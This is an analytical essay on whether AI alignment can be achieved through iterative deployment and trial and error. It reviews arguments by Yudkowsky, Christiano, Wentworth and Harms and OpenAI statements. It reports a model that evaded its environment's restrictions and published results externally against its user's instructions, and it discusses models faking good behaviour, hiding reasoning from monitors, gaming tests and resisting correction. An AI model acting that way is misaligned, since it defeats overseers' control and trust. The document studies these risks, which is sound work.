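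He concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. An aircraft company can't sell planes that keep crashing, but an AI company might sell a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. He thinks this lack of pressure makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

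Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about the order in which problems will appear. Yudkowsky suggests that AI systems may become able to fake good behaviour when only about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence have appeared, so the rest would first appear in systems that can already hide them. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can study those problems too. This is convincing if researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, but a fix that only makes deception harder to detect would look the same from outside as one that works.

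Discussion of the 2026 essay narrowed the dispute. Yudkowsky's defenders stressed that he had never denied that people can learn something before the critical try, but doubts that they can learn enough. One compared his critics to a painter who is asked whether her sales will cover the rent and answers that sales bring in money. Sam Marks, one of the critics, then restated that he expects critical tries but thinks work with weaker AI systems can substantially reduce the risk at each one. The essay hadn't changed his mind, because the disagreement is about how much such work helps. The essay gives no reason to settle on a particular amount, and historical analogies probably can't provide one.

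Some researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Such a large change in one expert's estimate also suggests that the evidence only weakly constrains the number.

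### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI relies on *iterative deployment*, releasing AI systems step by step and learning from their use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company once expected AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe. The company adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

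According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the statement because he thought it biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If the danger is a failure that hasn't happened yet, that evidence may not exist in time to prevent it.

OpenAI's latest argument, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), is based on a failure during limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model did things that the company's tests had not revealed. In one case, it got around the restrictions on its environment and published results outside the company, although its user had asked it to share them only internally. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

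OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can stop it. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

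This is a good example of what defenders of trial and error have in mind, since a small, monitored trial exposed a problem before many people had access. But although OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, outsiders had already seen the new technique and used it in their own work. That was harmless here, but it wouldn't have been if the model had published something dangerous.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and for its candour, but thought the model was still severely misaligned. He thought the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to evade restrictions without removing its inclination to try. He argues that iteration can work if it finds the underlying problem, but that repeatedly patching the latest symptom creates a "time bomb". OpenAI did change the model as well as the monitor, though Mowshowitz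 doubts that forgotten instructions were the real cause. Comparing how often the model tries to get around restrictions before and after the changes would help to settle this, but counting the attempts the monitor stops would not.

Researchers at Anthropic described a similar cycle for training in 2025. They would audit a model during training, rewind when they found signs of misalignment, and try again using what they had learned. If they kept failing in the same ways, they would change the plan. This last step matters because a cycle of retries can select for models that merely pass the audit. Suppose only 10 percent of attempts produce a safe model, and the audit passes every safe model but also 5 percent of unsafe ones. The chance that the first model to pass is safe is then:

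0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If half of the attempts produced a safe model, the same audit would give 95 percent. Retrying is therefore much more trustworthy when the training method is already fairly good.

### Looking for conditions in which iteration works

Wentworth has used his essay to argue that current methods definitely can't produce a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and probably fail. But he doubts anyone can know it would fail, so he looks for conditions under which it might succeed.

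He starts with an AI system roughly equal to a thousand fast-working people with IQs of 150. It already behaves corrigibly in situations like those in its training, but its idea of corrigibility is flawed. People control how many copies run and how fast, and the system thinks in language they can read. Specialists study its internal workings, set traps for misbehaviour and try to break its containment. The person in charge is wise and cautious, and there is no commercial or political rivalry.

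Harms then responds to Wentworth's reasons. The system might suddenly become more capable, but paranoid observers could notice and shut it down. It might hide problems, but a mostly corrigible system would also search its own thinking for faults and report them. He finds it hardest to answer the objection that nobody can define corrigibility exactly, but he hopes it is a simpler target than human values as a whole. Philosophers might also check the system's ideas after other programs had paraphrased them to remove its persuasive wording.

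He puts the chance that sudden jumps in capability ruin the project at 25 percent, deception at 50 percent and confusion about the goal at 70 percent. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms presents this as thinking out loud, and the result is sensitive to his guesses. Raising each risk by 10 percentage points cuts the chance of success to about 5 percent. If the three failures tend to occur in the same worlds, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. These odds apply only under his generous conditions and would presumably be lower in a race between companies.

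In the comments, Wentworth objected that training can't reward a system for really searching its own mind for faults, only for appearing to. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student who gets one equation right may be cheating, but a student who solves harder ones alone and explains the principles has probably learned algebra. Wentworth thinks this kind of reasoning rarely works in practice, because people misunderstand how the behaviour they observe relates to the property they care about, so they may not even revise their beliefs in the right direction. He thinks fields with this problem mostly fail to make progress unless they find a way round it, such as having enough customers who can recognise a bad product.

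Wentworth's objection is strong where nobody can recognise a correct answer and weaker where people can. In the MONA programming experiment, a separate set of good tests showed that a model had learned to write useless ones, so the researchers didn't need to inspect its reasoning. The algebra teacher can also recognise a correct answer, because they know algebra, but the people judging Harms's system would still be working out what corrigibility is.

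### Whether weaker systems fail like stronger ones

Christiano's position depends on future systems failing in ways that resemble the failures of today's systems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers some encouragement. It finds that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, likewise considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he calls generalisation, or how a system applies what it learned to new situations, the fundamental challenge of alignment, and thinks that researchers lack a satisfactory theory of it. In a recent security incident, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

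Developers could test the resemblance. Before training a new model, they could write down which failures they expect and choose safety methods using only older models. If they predicted nearly all the serious failures over several generations, Christiano's view would be much more plausible. Unforeseen failures like those of OpenAI's persistent model count against it, although that case also shows that people can survive an unforeseen failure and learn from it.

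Yudkowsky worries most about the change from systems that couldn't take over to ones that could, and even a long run of good predictions would not cover that change. Researchers can try to make a system believe it has an opportunity to take over, but a very capable one may recognise the test.

### Whether failures show before they are fatal

OpenAI could respond to its model's failures partly because the model wrote openly, in its reasoning and to its user, that it was evading a safeguard. Mowshowitz considers such warnings lucky, since a more strategic system would not reveal what it was doing.

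Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI avoids training on that text so that the models have no incentive to disguise it. Pachocki reports that monitoring this reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, they are getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He thinks researchers may be able to overcome these difficulties.

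Researchers could usefully train models with hidden faults and ask auditors to find them without being told what they are. If auditors kept finding nearly all the faults as models became more capable, there would be more reason to expect a warning. If their success rate fell, a clean record would be weaker evidence with each new model. The experiment would still cover only faults that somebody had thought to plant. Yudkowsky similarly argues that producing dangerous behaviour early to study it helps only if researchers anticipate the right problems and their solutions still work later.

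### Whether anyone can stop in time

A visible failure helps only if people can respond before it is too late:

detection lag + action lag < time from the first sign until nobody can stop the system

A reader of *Irretrievability* analysed Yudkowsky's examples by comparing, in effect, the time needed to detect and correct a failure with the time before it became irreversible. Viking 1 immediately lost its only means of correction. In the Mars Observer, the danger grew for months, but no sensor detected it. A very capable AI could leave less time for correction by acting quickly, and could delay detection and correction by hiding what it does or interfering with the controls. Interpretability could help by revealing a problem earlier, which might turn a critical failure into an ordinary one.

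OpenAI did stop when it saw trouble, and it accepts that its usual approach may have limits. Its *AI progress and recommendations* considers the possibility that superintelligence spreads too fast for society to adapt in the normal way. Pachocki goes further and argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He also sees a reason to continue, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. His essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out.

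Developers could measure their action lag with unannounced drills that record how long it takes to halt a system everywhere it runs. Their willingness to halt it is harder to test. OpenAI paused a model that only some of its own staff were using, which costs far less than withdrawing a product. A company would provide stronger evidence by withdrawing a profitable model because of a warning sign, before anyone had been harmed and while its competitors kept selling theirs.
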